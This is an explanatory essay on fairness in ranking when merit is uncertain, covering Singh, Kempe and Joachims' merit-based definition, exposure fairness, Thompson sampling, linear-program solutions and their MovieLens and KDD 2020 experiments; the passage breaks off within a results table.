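# Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty: Singh, Kempe and Joachims on Ranking by Estimated Merit

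## How were rankings made fair before this paper?

Search engines, online shops, job sites and admissions offices all use rankings, which are ordered lists, and the order largely decides who or what people look at first. Fair ranking is the branch of computer science that studies what the maker of a ranking owes to those who appear in it. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue that much of the unfairness in rankings comes from uncertainty. Whoever makes the list never sees how good the candidates really are, and works from imperfect signs such as grades, star ratings and recommendation letters.

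An agent is a person or thing being ranked, such as a job applicant, a film or a product. The principal is the platform, employer or university that produces the ranking and benefits when it is good. Merit is the quality that should determine an agent's place, such as how well an applicant would do the job.

Ashudeep Singh's 2021 Cornell University thesis was on fair exposure in ranking systems, and the computer science bibliography DBLP lists it with the papers that led up to it. David Kempe, a computer science professor at USC, works on the theory of algorithms, social networks and pricing, according to Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*. Thorsten Joachims, a professor at Cornell, studies how search systems learn from their users. He said in SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims* that ranking methods should assure sellers "they are getting the exposure they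 deserve".

### A small gap in score, a large gap in attention

People read lists from the top, and many stop early. Researchers describe this with position weights, which represent how much each position counts and never increase further down the list. A natural choice is the share of users who examine each position. Principals can measure that share with eye-tracking, or estimate it by swapping results and watching how the clicks change. A common substitute is the formula 1/log₂(1+j) for position j, which gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50. An agent's exposure is the attention it can expect, which is its position weight, or the average of its position weights if its position varies.

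Most ranking systems give each agent a score and sort by it. The score is usually relevance, the probability that a user will find the agent useful. Sorting by relevance goes back to Stephen Robertson's 1977 Probability Ranking Principle. When merit is only estimated, the same rule sorts agents by their average estimated merit, which gives the expected-merit ranking. This puts the agents most likely to be useful where most people will see them, and under the usual measures no other order serves the user better. Shubham Singh, Kash and Ohannessian observe in *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) that score-and-sort is still the field's main paradigm, but they argue that it cannot reach every good compromise between usefulness and fairness.

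Sorting, however, ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of 0.001 gives the same higher place as a lead of 0.5. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrated this with six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. In their example, a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who search would find the applicant relevant.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Position weight |
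|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, a difference of about 4%. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less. (Singh and Joachims give this gap as 30%, but their own formula for the weights yields 45%, which makes the example stronger.) Sorting turned a small gap in relevance into a large gap in exposure, even though nobody in the example set out to favour men.

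### Exposure in proportion to relevance

The remedy in the 2018 paper is to treat exposure as a good that the principal distributes, and to constrain how it is distributed. Singh and Joachims offer several constraints and stress that no single one suits every application. The simplest requires equal average exposure across groups. Because it ignores relevance, it can make a ranking much less useful. If the three women had relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would still require the same even split, and employers would find an almost irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place.

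Later work most often took up the proportionality condition, which requires the ratio of average exposure to average relevance to be the same for every group. In the example of the six applicants, the position weights add up to 3.30 in any order. Splitting that total in the ratio of the groups' average relevances, 0.79 for the men to 0.76 for the women, gives the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54.

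No fixed order can deliver this split. Of the total of 3.30, the men are due 1.68 and the women 1.62. But first place alone is worth 1.00, so the group that takes it gets at least 1.74, even if its other two members are in the two lowest places, and that is more than either group is due.

So the principal needs a lottery over rankings, which the 2021 paper calls a ranking distribution. One lottery that works puts a man first, the three women next and the other two men last with probability 0.68, and swaps the men and women with probability 0.32. Each ranking favors one group too much, but the average is right. Applicants experience that average when the same search runs thousands of times a day. Singh and Joachims also suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same ranking.

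Many lotteries meet the condition, and some serve employers better than others. To pick the best one, Singh and Joachims needed a compact way to represent a lottery.

### How a table of probabilities stands in for a lottery

Six applicants can be ranked in 720 orders, so fully describing a lottery over rankings takes 720 probabilities. Exposure depends only on how likely each agent is to land in each position. For example, a lottery over three agents might produce the order ABC with probability 0.5, BAC with probability 0.3, and ACB with probability 0.2.

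| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1 because every agent must land somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because somebody must fill every position. Mathematicians call such a table a doubly stochastic matrix. To get an agent's exposure, multiply its row by the position weights and add up:

exposure of agent i = Σⱼ P(i, j) × w(j)

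where P(i, j) is the probability that agent i lands in position j and w(j) is the weight of that position. Agent B, for example, gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 0.72.

The same table gives the expected usefulness of the list, which is each agent's exposure multiplied by its relevance, summed over the agents. Exposure and usefulness are both linear in the entries of the table, and so are the conditions that rows and columns add up to 1. Finding the most useful fair lottery is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. For six applicants, it has 36 unknowns, while a direct search would have 720.

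The solution is a table, but an employer needs a ranked list. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mixture of plain rankings, and a simple procedure finds such a mixture. In the table above, we first pick an order whose cells are all above zero, such as A, B, C, with cells 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The smallest is 0.5, so we give that order a probability of 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from each of its cells. Next we can pick B, A, C, whose cells are now all 0.3, so it gets a probability of 0.3. Subtracting again leaves A, C, B with 0.2, which completes the original lottery.

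Recovering the original lottery is luck in this case. If all nine cells were one third, the lottery could choose with equal probability among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or among the other three. Both options give every agent the same chance at every position, so the choice doesn't affect exposure. The number of rankings also stays manageable, since n agents need at most (n − 1)² + 1 different rankings, which is 26 for six applicants.

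For the job-seeker example, the best proportional lottery mixes three rankings and reduces usefulness to employers very little. Even the blunter rule of equal exposure lowered the usefulness score only from 3.8193 to 3.8031, about 0.4%, when Singh and Joachims ran it, and the proportional rule lowered it by less. These losses are small largely because all six applicants in the example are nearly as good as each other.

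Sometimes no lottery can give each group its exact share of exposure. With three agents in each group and these weights, one group can get at most 1.82 times the other's exposure, which is too little for a group twice as relevant. A rule about group averages also leaves gaps within each group, so the third man remains as far behind the first as before. Singh and Joachims note that one can shrink each group to a single member, which comes close to a rule that Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum proposed independently in the same year.

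### Learning the policy, and evening out over time

Two follow-up papers brought the idea closer to working systems. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) pointed out that the earlier exposure methods assumed the relevances were known, whereas a real system has to learn them. They trained a model that ranks by lottery. It picks an agent for first place at random, with better odds for higher scores, then picks second place from those left, and so on. Training rewards usefulness and subtracts a penalty for unfair exposure. They also relaxed strict proportionality to a one-sided rule, under which an agent with more merit may not get more exposure per unit of merit than an agent with less. This rule allows for cases where one agent is excellent and the rest are nearly worthless, since even the nearly worthless agents will get some attention wherever they are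 ranked.

In *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020), Morik, Singh and colleagues studied rankings that change as users respond. Their example is a news page with ten articles from right-leaning sources and ten from left-leaning ones, where 51% of readers want only right-leaning articles and 49% want only left-leaning ones. Sorting by average relevance puts all the right-leaning articles above all the left-leaning ones. Their algorithm, FairCo, tracks each group's exposure relative to its merit and moves groups that have had too little exposure up the ranking, so fairness builds up over many visitors. FairCo estimates merit from clicks, correcting for people's tendency to click more on items near the top.

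Exposure is still used as a standard of fairness. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) describe fairness of exposure as the most common fairness objective in ranking, although they object that dividing exposure fairly is not enough to keep users on a dating site. Exposure is used less consistently in hiring. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, credit the 2018 paper with identifying exposure as the right unit for ranked candidates, but none of the nine measures in their audit is exposure.

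### Two other ideas of fairness

Another line of work measures how many members of each group appear near the top of the list. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich compared the make-up of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with that of the whole pool. Meike Zehlike and colleagues went further and required a minimum share of a protected group at every cutoff from the top. Such rules are easy to state and check, and they don't depend on accurate relevance scores. But they can leave much of the exposure gap in place. Suppose a rule requires at least one woman in the top three of the job-seeker list and two in the top five. Putting women in third, fifth and sixth place satisfies it, but their average exposure is still 40% below the men's. A stricter quota would close the gap, but because quotas don't take merit into account, they provide no basis for deciding how strict to be.

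Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012: people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar outcomes. This fits the six applicants well, but applying it requires a measure of distance between people, and there is rarely agreement on one. For example, someone would have to put a number on how far apart two students with averages of 3.9 and 3.8 are if one took harder courses. Singh and colleagues share Dwork's concern with individuals but avoid the distance measure by using the grades to estimate merit and how certain that estimate is.

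### An estimate in the place of merit

The exposure methods take merit from a relevance score. The 2018 paper assumes the true relevances are known and notes that in practice one would plug in estimates. The 2019 paper learns from examples with relevance labels and defines merit as a function of the label. FairCo's estimates improve as clicks come in, but on each visit the algorithm uses the current estimate as if it were final. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the related complaint that the fair-ranking literature allocates attention by worthiness but leaves worthiness under-defined.

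Part of the case for proportional exposure would hold even with perfect knowledge. In the news example, the 51% and the 49% of readers differ in taste, and no further data would make it reasonable to bury what nearly half of them want. But leaving out uncertainty does matter when the ranking depends on something like a job applicant's future performance or a product's quality.

Singh and colleagues imagine two products with ten reviews each, averaging 3.9 and 3.8 stars. If merit is the star average, a proportional rule gives the first product about 2.6% more exposure, and would do the same if each had ten thousand reviews. But if individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, and nothing else is known, ten reviews make it only about 59% likely that the first product is better, while ten thousand make it all but certain. Singh and colleagues argue that the principal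 must treat the two products alike because of uncertainty about which is better, not because 3.9 is close to 3.8.

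## What is a fair ranking when merit is only estimated?

When the principal knows every agent's merit, sorting by merit is both fair and in the principal's interest, since it gives the most useful list and puts nobody below an agent with less merit. When merit is uncertain, fairness and self-interest can conflict. If one product averages 3.9 stars and another averages 3.8, the principal may put the worse one first whichever it chooses. Singh and colleagues therefore define fairness in terms of probabilities, starting with an axiom about two agents. If A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ or more, then a fair policy treats A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more.

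The axiom protects both agents. Suppose that, given ten reviews of each product, A is better than B with probability 59%. Then A should come first at least 59% of the time, and B at least 41%. These minimums add up to 100%, so the principal must rank A first exactly 59% of the time. Singh and colleagues defend the axiom as an intuition about fairness when information is limited, without trying to prove it. They point out that it becomes the familiar rule for known merit as the uncertainty shrinks.

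### The definition for a whole list

In a longer list, how high an agent deserves to be depends on everyone else's merit too. The definition therefore compares two probabilities for each agent and each cutoff k: the chance that the policy puts the agent in the top k places, and the chance that the agent's merit is among the k highest. A ranking distribution is φ-fair if, for every agent i and every k,

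P(i, 1) + P(i, 2) + … + P(i, k) ≥ φ × Pr(i is among the top k by merit)

P(i, j) is the probability that agent i is ranked in position j. With φ = 1, an applicant with a 30% chance of being among the ten best must be ranked in the top ten at least 30% of the time.

The probability on the right comes from the merit distribution, Γ, which describes what the principal can infer about all the agents' merits from the evidence. Grades, stars and letters matter only through Γ. Because Γ is a joint distribution, it also captures how the agents' merits are correlated. If two students took the same class with a generous grader, the principal may be unsure how good either is but still fairly sure which is better, because the grader's generosity raised both marks equally.

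Singh and colleagues also want principals to express their value judgments through Γ. Suppose an admissions officer suspects that wealthy applicants owe part of their test scores to tutors. They would rather have the officer write down how likely each level of merit is, given the score and the family's wealth, than simply subtract some points, because others can then examine and dispute the assumption. A Γ that is biased against a group will still produce a biased ranking.

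The number φ, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of each agent's due that the principal must deliver. Fairness usually makes the ranking less useful to the principal, and a policymaker can choose φ to set how much fairness to require. At φ = 0, the principal may rank the agents in any order. At φ = 0.5, the product with a 41% chance of being better must come first at least 20.5% of the time. Any φ above 0 rules out a fixed order when two agents each have some chance of being the best, since both must sometimes come first.

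### Why full fairness leaves only one table of probabilities

The simplest way to satisfy the definition in full is Thompson sampling, which draws one set of merits at random from Γ and sorts the agents by it. If an agent has the third-highest merit in 20% of draws, it ranks third in 20% of rankings. Each agent's probability of ranking in the top k therefore equals the probability that its merit is among the top k, so the policy is 1-fair.

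Every other 1-fair policy has the same placement probabilities. To see why, suppose the true order of merit among three agents is ABC with probability 0.5, BAC with probability 0.3 and ACB with probability 0.2.

| | Chance of being the best | Chance of being among the best two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

Exactly k agents are always among the top k by merit, so the chances in each column add up to k. The placement probabilities also add up to k, because any ranking has exactly k agents in its top k places. Every agent must therefore get exactly its floor at every cutoff. For example, putting B first more than 30% of the time would leave less than 70% for A, which is below A's floor. Subtracting one column from the next gives the chance of each single place, so B comes second with probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

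Usefulness depends only on these probabilities, so all 1-fair policies are equally useful to the principal. When φ is below 1, the floors total only φ × k, and the principal can allocate the rest in its own interest.

### How the rule differs from proportional exposure

The same two products, A with 3.9 stars and B with 3.8, illustrate how the new rule differs from the older ones. Merit is the average an item would reach with unlimited reviews, and individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 1 star. The table gives the share of rankings in which A comes first.

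| Rule | 10 reviews each | 100 reviews each | 1,000 reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by average | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exposure proportional to average | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Thompson sampling ranking | 59% | 76% | 99% |

The proportional rule splits the total exposure of 1 + 0.63 in the ratio 3.9 to 3.8, so A gets 0.826 by coming first 53% of the time. Under Thompson sampling, how often A comes first depends heavily on the number of reviews. With n reviews each, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.45 stars for ten reviews and 0.045 for a thousand. A lead of 0.1 stars is well within the noise with ten reviews but more than two standard errors with a thousand.

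With a thousand reviews, however, A's expected exposure is 57% higher than B's, although its average is less than 3% higher. Once merit is known, the definition permits a fixed order, and at φ = 1 it requires one. If the relevances of the six job applicants were exact, the three men would take the top three places every time. Singh and Joachims had objected to this "winner-take-all" result even when relevances are known. The 2021 paper adds uncertainty as a reason for sharing attention, but its definition of fairness does not include their earlier one.

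For Singh and colleagues, an agent has a complaint only when someone with less merit does better, and the size of the difference in merit is irrelevant. Devic, Kempe and colleagues concede in a 2023 follow-up, *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, that this is "an extreme notion of meritocracy", but reply that nobody ever knows merit perfectly.

The strength of that reply depends on what merit means. If an applicant's merit is the share of employers who would be interested, a busy job site can measure it almost exactly, and the ranking becomes a fixed order. If merit is whether the employer now searching will be interested, it stays uncertain however much data the site collects. The man with a relevance of 0.80 would then outrank the woman with 0.75 only about 52.5% of the time, assuming that the employer's interest in one is independent of interest in the other and that a coin flip breaks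 ties.

The Thompson sampling figures also assume that the principal can specify Γ. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, doubt that research funders can, because statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice and funders generally have no record of true quality to check a model against. They also prove that a funder with a full probability model could always maximise its expected benefit without a lottery. Anyone who accepts Γ therefore needs a reason other than expected benefit to randomise, and for Singh and colleagues that reason is fairness.

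Goldberg and colleagues' own method needs only a range of plausible quality for each proposal, and treats the order of two proposals as unknown if their ranges overlap. This requires less information from the funder but also discards information. In the illustration, the 95% confidence intervals for A and B still overlap slightly after a thousand reviews each. With one prize to award, the method would choose between them by coin toss, even though A has about a 99% probability of being better.

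### Only the order of merits counts

Γ describes how large the merits are, but the fairness definition uses only their order. Singh and colleagues prove that replacing every merit v with f(v), for any strictly increasing function f, does not change which policies are φ-fair, because the same agents stay in the top k. The principal therefore never has to decide how much better a 3.9 is than a 3.8. Proportional exposure does depend on the scale. If a site numbered its stars 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, item A would have to come first 54% of the time rather than 53%. The effect is small here, but Goldberg and colleagues note that grant reviewers' scales are arbitrary, so it is an advantage not to rely on them.

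The drawback is that an enormous success counts no more than a narrow win. In Singh and colleagues' example, agent A certainly has a merit of 1, while agent B has merit M with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. If M is 1,000, B's expected merit is 10, so ranking by expected merit always puts B first. A fully fair policy can put B first only 1% of the time, whether M is 2 or a billion. If one unit of merit represents a thousand citations over the next century, A is a solid grant applicant and B is one whose project will probably fail but might change the field. Many funding agencies say they want to support applicants like B.

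Actual grant lotteries can give B a much better chance. Most of the lotteries that Goldberg and colleagues describe, including the one New Zealand's Health Research Council started in 2013, set a minimum quality and give every proposal above it an equal chance. If A and B both pass and there is money for one, B's chance is 50%. Supporters even count it as a benefit that such lotteries encourage high-risk proposals.

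Singh and colleagues answer that the problem is measuring merit by citations. An agency that values breakthroughs should define merit accordingly, for instance as the probability that the work will attract more than 100,000 citations. B's merit is then about 0.01 (if M is above 100) and A's is close to 0, so the agency can choose B every time. They consider it a strength of their definition of fairness that it exposes differences between the merit a principal claims to value and the merit it actually wants. Devic and colleagues add the opposite case, in which an employer filling a job that needs only basic competence could define merit as the probability of reaching that level.

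This reply resolves the example but would justify too much. It treats uncertainty about the outcome of B's project as part of merit rather than as uncertainty about merit, so the ranking no longer needs a lottery. Any principal that dislikes lotteries could do the same. An employer could define an applicant's merit as her expected performance given her file. The employer would know that number exactly, so the "fully fair" ranking would be the expected-merit ranking that Singh and colleagues set out to criticise. Their introduction also weighs against the reply, since it counts the random process that determines an employee's performance as a source of uncertainty about merit.

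One repair would be to require that merit be a fact about the agent rather than about the principal's opinion, such as a project's real chance of a breakthrough. The agency can't be sure whether that chance is 0.5% or 2%, so some uncertainty would remain, and so would some reason to randomise. Singh and colleagues don't impose this condition. They rely on principals to state their definition of merit carefully, so the strength of the reply depends on how closely that definition is scrutinised.

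### Places or pairs?

The axiom concerns pairs of agents, while the definition concerns positions in the ranking. The two are equivalent when there are only two agents, but with three or more, a policy can satisfy either one and violate the other.

Suppose the principal considers all six orders of agents A, B and C equally likely to be right. Picking ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability gives every agent a one-third chance of each place, which is 1-fair. Yet A comes before B two times out of three, although B is just as likely to be better. Picking ABC or CBA with equal probability puts every agent ahead of every other agent half the time, but B never comes first.

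Singh and colleagues call the pairwise version "equally valid" but prefer the placement version, mainly for computational reasons. The only linear programs they know for the pairwise version need a variable for every possible ranking, or 3,628,800 for ten agents, while the table of placement probabilities needs 100. A principal that uses the Thompson sampling ranking satisfies both versions, because the draw reproduces the whole distribution of true orders. A principal that computes a table and then splits it into rankings is not guaranteed to satisfy both, and may end up with a lottery like the one over ABC, BCA and CAB.

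### The lifting axiom, and agents who want different things

Devic and colleagues, whose number includes one of the 2021 authors, admit that the top-k requirement was "somewhat ad hoc". They derive it from a broader principle, the lifting axiom, which turns a fairness rule for known merits into one for uncertain merits:

1. Choose a rule that would be fair if everyone knew the merits.
2. Choose the outcomes that matter for fairness and express each as a number, with higher numbers being better.
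3. Imagine drawing the merits from Γ, revealing them and applying the rule. Work out the average of each number over all such draws.
4. Call a policy φ-fair if it achieves at least φ times that average for every number.

The idea is that no agent should do worse because the principal doesn't know the agents' merits. If the merits were known, the principal would sort the agents by merit, and each agent would get a 1 for being in the top k and a 0 otherwise. Averaging these numbers over the possible merits gives each agent's chance of belonging in the top k, which leads to the 2021 definition.

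The derivation shows which choices have to be made, but not how to make them. If the numbers indicated which of two agents comes first, the same axiom would yield the pairwise version. A principal could presumably also use proportional exposure as the rule for known merits and extend it to uncertain merits, combining the concerns of the 2018 and 2021 papers. Devic and colleagues leave the choice of numbers to experts in each field.

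The axiom clearly adds room for different preferences. Everyone in a ranking wants first place, but applicants may want different jobs. Suppose there are two jobs, and two equally qualified applicants prefer different ones. A rule that only requires similar treatment for similar people would allow a coin toss, which gives both applicants the job they don't prefer half the time. Devic and colleagues want each applicant to get the job she prefers.

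When merits are known, Devic and colleagues allow a job to go to someone with less merit for it than another applicant only if that other applicant has a job she likes better. Economists call such an assignment a stable matching, and the Gale–Shapley procedure finds one. Each applicant applies to her favourite job. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant with the most merit for its job and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until everyone has a job. When the applicants do the applying, each gets the job she likes most among those she could have in any stable matching, and Devic and colleagues chose this version to favour the applicants. An applicant's floor is the probability, over draws from Γ, that the procedure gives her one of her k favourite jobs. Drawing one set of merits and running the procedure is 1-fair, just as in ranking.

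Different preferences are also a better reason than computing time to choose places over pairs. *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four students and four university seats, a to d. Students 1 and 3 like seat a best and b second, students 2 and 4 like b best and a second, and all of them put c third and d last. The true order of merit is equally likely to be 4, 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 4, 2.

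If the university draws one of these orders and lets the students pick in turn, student 1 gets b or d and student 2 gets a or d, each with probability one half. Both would gain if student 1 swapped the chance of b for student 2's chance of a, and nobody else would lose. A pairwise rule forbids the trade, because student 1 would sometimes get a when student 3, who always has more merit than student 1, missed out on it. The top-k rule of Devic and colleagues allows it, since everyone still gets at least their floor. The trade also shows that full fairness no longer determines the probabilities. It raises the average number of students who get their first choice from one to two, whereas only one agent can come first in a ranking.

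Devic and colleagues also replace a flawed proof in the 2021 paper by Singh and colleagues. Principals often have to estimate the floors by sampling from Γ, and the proof was meant to show that small errors in these estimates do little harm. Devic and colleagues found a mistake in it that apparently can't be fixed, and they supplied a correct proof that also covers rankings.

The matching version has a weakness that the ranking version does not, because employers and universities have interests, unlike positions in a list. *Improving Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, a 2024 workshop paper, objects that the guarantees of Devic and colleagues protect only applicants. An employer's interests count only as far as the principal includes them in the overall usefulness it maximises, so no single employer has a guaranteed minimum like an applicant's. The workshop paper proposes axioms that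 protect both sides.

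## How much usefulness does a fair ranking give up?

A fair principal sometimes has to put an agent it expects to be worse above one it expects to be better. The cost depends on what the principal gains from each position. Singh and colleagues define the principal's utility by multiplying each agent's merit by the weight of its position and adding up the results:

utility = Σₖ w(k) × merit of the agent in position k

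The principal doesn't know the merits, so it can only aim for the highest average over Γ. Because the formula is a plain sum, only each agent's expected merit affects this average, however the merits are correlated:

expected utility = Σᵢ Σₖ P(i, k) × (expected merit of i) × w(k)

Different principals can weight the places in a ranking differently. A recruiter who will interview the first five applicants in any order gives those five places equal weight and the rest none. The formula also covers a shop that earns four times as much from a product twice as good, because the shop can use profit as its measure of merit. Doing so doesn't change any product's floor, since fairness depends only on the order of merits. The formula does not cover lists whose entries affect each other's value, such as a page of ten nearly identical products.

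Under this formula, no order beats the expected-merit ranking. Suppose a list puts agent y in position j and agent x lower down in position k, although x has the higher expected merit. Swapping them changes the expected utility by

(w(j) − w(k)) × (expected merit of x − expected merit of y)

Neither factor can be negative, so the swap never lowers expected utility. If the first two products are expected to deserve 3.8 and 3.9 stars, swapping them to put the better one first adds 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.037. Repeating such swaps sorts the whole list by expected merit. A lottery over lists can't do better, because its expected utility is an average of theirs.

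### Two ways to be partly fair

A principal that must be φ-fair can use the mixing policy, which produces the Thompson sampling ranking with probability φ and the expected-merit ranking otherwise. The Thompson sampling ranking alone contributes φ times what full fairness would give each agent. The loss in usefulness is proportional to φ, so it is half as large at φ = 1/2 as at full fairness.

A linear program can often do better by finding the table of placement probabilities that maximises the expected utility above while giving every agent at least its φ-fair floor at every cutoff k. As before, the entries must lie between 0 and 1, and every row and column must add up to 1.

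The principal then splits the table into rankings, as with proportional exposure. The mixing policy's table meets the same conditions, so the program's solution is never worse than that policy. For 40 agents, about 44,000 draws from Γ are enough to estimate every agent's chance of belonging in the top k to within one percentage point, with at least 97.5% probability. Solving the program takes much longer than sorting, but Singh and colleagues consider it feasible for several hundred agents.

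The paper's example with three agents shows where the program saves utility. Agent a certainly has a merit of 1, while b and c each independently have a merit of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The position weights are 1, 1 and 0, so the principal cares only about who is in the top two. Coin tosses break ties.

| Merits of b and c | Probability | Thompson sampling ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1/4 | a first, then b and c in random order |
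| One 1, one 0 | 1/2 | a and the agent with merit 1 in random order, then the other |
| Both 1 | 1/4 | All three in random order |

Agent a therefore comes first with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 14/24. It misses the top two only when all three agents tie and it draws last place, which happens with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 2/24. The other two agents share the remaining probability.

| | Chance of being the best | Chance of being among the best two |
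|---|---|---|
| a | 14/24 | 22/24 |
| b | 5/24 | 13/24 |
| c | 5/24 | 13/24 |

The expected merits are 1 for a and 1/2 for each of the other two. The principal gets the best utility, 3/2, whenever a is in the top two, and 1 when a comes third. Full fairness requires a to come third in 2/24 of rankings, so its average utility is 3/2 − 1/2 × 2/24 = 35/24.

Suppose the principal always keeps a in the top two. Agents b and c then share the other place, so each is in the top two with probability 12/24. This meets their floor of φ × 13/24 as long as φ is at most 12/13. The floors for first place can also be met, because the principal can reorder the top two without losing utility. At φ = 12/13, for example, a can come first with probability 8/13 and b and c with probability 5/26 each. Above 12/13, a must sometimes come third, and the best utility is 2 − 13φ/24. The mixing policy sometimes puts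 a third whenever φ is above 0, and its utility is 3/2 − φ/24.

| φ | Linear program | Mixing policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.479 |
| 12/13 | 1.500 | 1.462 |
| 1 | 1.458 | 1.458 |

Even full fairness gives up less than 3% of the utility here, but the loss has no such limit in general. In the earlier case of the safe agent A and the long shot B, with M at 1,000 and only first place counting, always choosing B gives an expected utility of 10. The fully fair policy gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a loss of 89%. The loss is large when an agent that is probably not the best might be far better than the rest. Singh and colleagues leave open how much worse the mixing policy can be than the linear program, which matters because the mixing policy is much simpler to run.

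### What the film ratings show

Singh and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings that 600 people gave to 9,000 films. They defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users, which is unknown because most users have not rated most films. For each of 18 genres, the principal had to rank 40 randomly chosen films using only a random 10% of the ratings, or about one per film on average.

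Their model assumes that each film has its own unknown probabilities of receiving one, two, three, four or five stars. A Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, represents what the principal knows about them. It starts from the share of each rating in the whole dataset, weighted as one rating, and adds the film's own ratings. A film with a single five-star rating therefore has an expected merit halfway between 5 and the overall average. For a fair ranking, the principal draws a set of probabilities from each film's distribution and sorts the films by the average ratings these imply.

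The researchers measured quality by NDCG, which is a ranking's utility under the logarithmic weights divided by that of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Over 20 runs with different films and ratings, full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point. When they varied the amount of data, the position weights and the starting assumption, the drop was at most 2 percent. The linear program reduced the loss further, especially at high values of φ. Singh and colleagues call the loss small but add that the industry considers a 2 percent drop quite substantial.

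How much a one-point (0.01) loss in NDCG matters depends on what a random order would score. With star ratings, a random order scores high because even a poor film has two or three stars. If individual ratings vary by about one star, the model implies that films' true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the true averages of 40 films follow a bell curve with that standard deviation and a mean of 3.5 stars, a random order would have an NDCG of about 0.93. Perfect knowledge could then add only 0.07, so a one-point loss is a seventh of the possible gain over a random order.

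This is a known weakness of the measure. In *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, Karmaker and Feng (2022) point out that a random order can score very high when most items are good, and propose measuring scores from a random order's expected score instead of from zero. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove that as lists grow, NDCG with logarithmic weights approaches 1 for every ranking method. NDCG can still distinguish better methods from worse ones on long lists, but the size of the difference means little by itself.

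A rough calculation suggests the drop could hardly have been large. Suppose merits and estimation errors both follow bell curves, and let R be the correlation between expected merit and true merit. Let G be what a perfect ranking gains over a random one. The expected-merit ranking then gains R × G, and the Thompson sampling ranking gains R² × G, because its random draw adds a second error. Full fairness therefore gives up (R − R²) × G, which is at most a quarter of G. With G at 0.07, the loss is at most about 1.8 points, however poor the data.

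The same calculation gives a better idea of what the principal loses. At R = 0.8, the fair ranking gives up a fifth of the advantage that sorting by expected merit has over a random order, even though NDCG falls by just over one point. A principal that pays for better data to gain half a point of NDCG would not consider that drop negligible. So the MovieLens result doesn't establish that a fair ranking gives up little usefulness, even for films.

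### What happened at KDD 2020

Singh and colleagues also tried the idea on real users. They built a site that recommended papers to participants at KDD 2020, an online data mining conference. Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used it. The researchers had randomly assigned these users to one of two rankings beforehand. 213 got papers in order of estimated relevance, and 248 got the Thompson sampling ranking.

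The relevance estimates came mainly from comparing the words in a paper with those in the user's own publications. To decide how uncertain each estimate was, the researchers started from the fact that reviewers had accepted every paper, so each must interest somebody. If a paper scored poorly with all users, they took this to mean that the system didn't know who would want it. They gave each paper a normal distribution around its estimated relevance, with a standard deviation δ chosen so that

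(the paper's highest score with any user) + 2δ = 1.1

A paper whose best score was 1 got a δ of 0.05, while one whose best score was 0.5 got a δ of 0.3 and moved around the list much more. This may well help papers on new subjects, whose vocabulary doesn't match anyone's past work. But the rule for setting δ is an assumption that nobody checked against how often the relevance scores were wrong.

The site showed five papers per page, and the researchers counted a paper as exposed when a user reached its page. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers get equal exposure and approaches 1 when one paper gets all of it, fell from 0.3302 to 0.2996. Both changes show that the fair ranking spread exposure more evenly, but not that each paper got the exposure it merited. An entirely random order would spread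 exposure even more evenly while ignoring relevance.

The users' behaviour gives a less clear picture.

| Average per user | Expected-merit ranking | Thompson sampling ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pages viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks | 0.32 | 0.61 |

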